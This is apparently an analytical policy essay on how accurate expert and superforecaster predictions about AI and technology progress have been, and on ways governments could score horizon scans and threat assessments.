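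Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this question and three AI tests, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts.

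Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The superforecasters' median prediction was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million, so the experts' prediction was 60 times too high. Green hydrogen also cost far more than either group expected. Experts are therefore not always too cautious about technology. The tournament covered only a few technologies, but the results fit the idea that people underestimate both how much physical equipment holds progress back and how fast software improves. A scan of AI combined with robotics or biology could easily contain both errors.

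Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than one person's answers, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. A panel that ignores the trend is therefore probably wasting some of its expertise, although trends can break, as AISI found in April 2026.

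Forecasters in earlier contests also guessed too low. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. The best model scored 50.3 per cent, far above what most thought plausible, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. It recommends frequent contests on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, so that organisers can learn whose predictions deserve more weight.

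People who expect rapid AI progress have done better on tests of their forecasts. Epoch AI analysed predictions about 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected it to match human workers at every task within about 15 years.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
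| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The hacking forecast was too low partly because some forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. The errors on revenue and public opinion are more worrying for policy, since governments care about AI's effects, not its test scores. These effects are harder to extrapolate because nobody has years of good data on most of them.

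The same people also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Their median probabilities were 60 per cent for cyber security, 65 per cent for models acting autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025. A government that ties a forecast to a company's own rating may be unable to score it if the company stops publishing that rating.

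More recent forecasts show that experts are still struggling to keep up with AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted in spring 2026 that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks, at 80 per cent success, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, already close to the median forecast for the end of the year.

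The institute had also asked many of the same people nine months earlier how much AI would change society by 2040. Superforecasters' average answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. If a panel keeps revising its answers in the same direction, its latest answer probably needs revising that way too. A government would notice this only if it asked the same people the same question more than once.

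AI models may soon make such checks cheaper. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did much worse than a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute used later results to estimate that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. A department could ask a model how likely every claim in a scan is and use the answers as a baseline for its own experts to beat.

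### When the small print decides

In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous questions in mathematics. *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Many who gave low figures said that such problems needed a creativity that current AI lacked. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, little more than a year after the survey.

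Yet the 10 per cent forecast for 2027 was probably too high. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize, accepts the solution, and its rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes finding this rule and cutting the 2027 estimate to 2 per cent because of it. Mayland gave 40 per cent for 2030, about twice the experts' median.

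Mayland can therefore expect an almost perfect score on the 2027 question, even though AI solved one of the problems in 2026. This is fair, since Mayland answered the question as written. But a science minister who saw only "2 per cent by 2027" would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how good AI was about to become at mathematics. A more useful question would have been when a computer-checked proof would appear.

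Wording can also make the same event count for or against a prediction. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard, and graded this a hit because Kimi K3 came first in web development. That first place would not have been enough to make the British claim about open models true, even if the claim had run to July 2026. The State of AI Report's predictions are specific enough to check, but the same organisation makes and grades them, and it records hits or partial hits without scoring a stated probability.

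### A list of issues after ten years

Scanners can check a list of issues without a Brier score by asking how much each issue came to matter. Conservation scientists did this with their first global horizon scan, from 2009. A decade later, they searched the scientific literature and news media for each of its 15 topics, according to *Ten Years On*.

| What had happened to the topic | Number of topics |
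|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five most successful topics included microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, which few people outside the field were discussing in 2009. Eleven of the 15 topics (73 per cent) had at least moderate effects. With so few topics, the method's long-run success rate could plausibly be between 45 and 92 per cent.

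This is encouraging, but the same research programme chose the topics and judged them, and a topic can attract articles without affecting wildlife much. The review also started from the scan's list, so it couldn't reveal important developments the scan had missed. A fairer test would include the topics the panel considered and rejected in 2009. If most of those had also become important, the panel's choices would have added little.

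Ten years is a long time to wait for a result in AI, so a team could review its list after one year, as long as it recorded "not yet" separately from "no".

### Different mistakes need different remedies

A single accuracy score doesn't show what went wrong. Missed events are the hardest errors to count because nobody wrote them down. The 2023 assessment doesn't discuss AI agents, although the espionage campaign two years later depended on them. It did state that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge, which was true but gave readers nothing specific to prepare for. To find what it has missed, a team could ask outsiders to name the ten most important AI developments of the past year, then search its old scans for each one.

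When a scan predicts the right event but the wrong date, the harm depends on whether the date was too early or too late. A hospital that prepares for automated attacks two years early spends some money too soon but may still benefit, while one that prepares two years late may have to cancel operations. The Brier score doesn't reflect this difference, so a department should also record the harm each error caused.

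A false alarm in a published assessment does more harm than one from a filter, because a reader can discard a wrongly flagged document in two minutes, but officials may spend years acting on a bad forecast. Anyone who had based climate policy on the tournament's carbon removal forecasts would have got almost none of the removal they expected. Too few false alarms can also be a bad sign, because if every danger on a government's list comes true, the list probably contains only obvious ones.

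Vague claims cannot be proved wrong because nobody can check them. In 2023 the UK government wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, but it gave no probability and did not say what proportion would count as large. It also judged that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware, but did not say how likely. A checkable version of the malware claim might be: "There is a 30 per cent chance that by the end of 2025 at least two of five named security companies will publish evidence of criminals using new malware written mainly by AI."

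Accuracy is hardest to judge when a warning helps prevent the event it predicted. In May 2026, Google found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way to use a weakness that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believed the attacker had developed it with AI, the first such case it had identified. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google says in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". A scanner who had forecast an 80 per cent chance of a mass attack that month would have had a squared error of 0.64, even though the warning was sound and someone had acted on it.

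One solution is to forecast both what will happen if people act and what will happen if they don't. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and called for urgent investment in resilience. If organisations make that investment and no serious attack succeeds by November 2028, critics may call the warning a false alarm. The NCSC could prepare for that now by publishing how many successful attacks it expects with and without the investment, and by recording which organisations invest.
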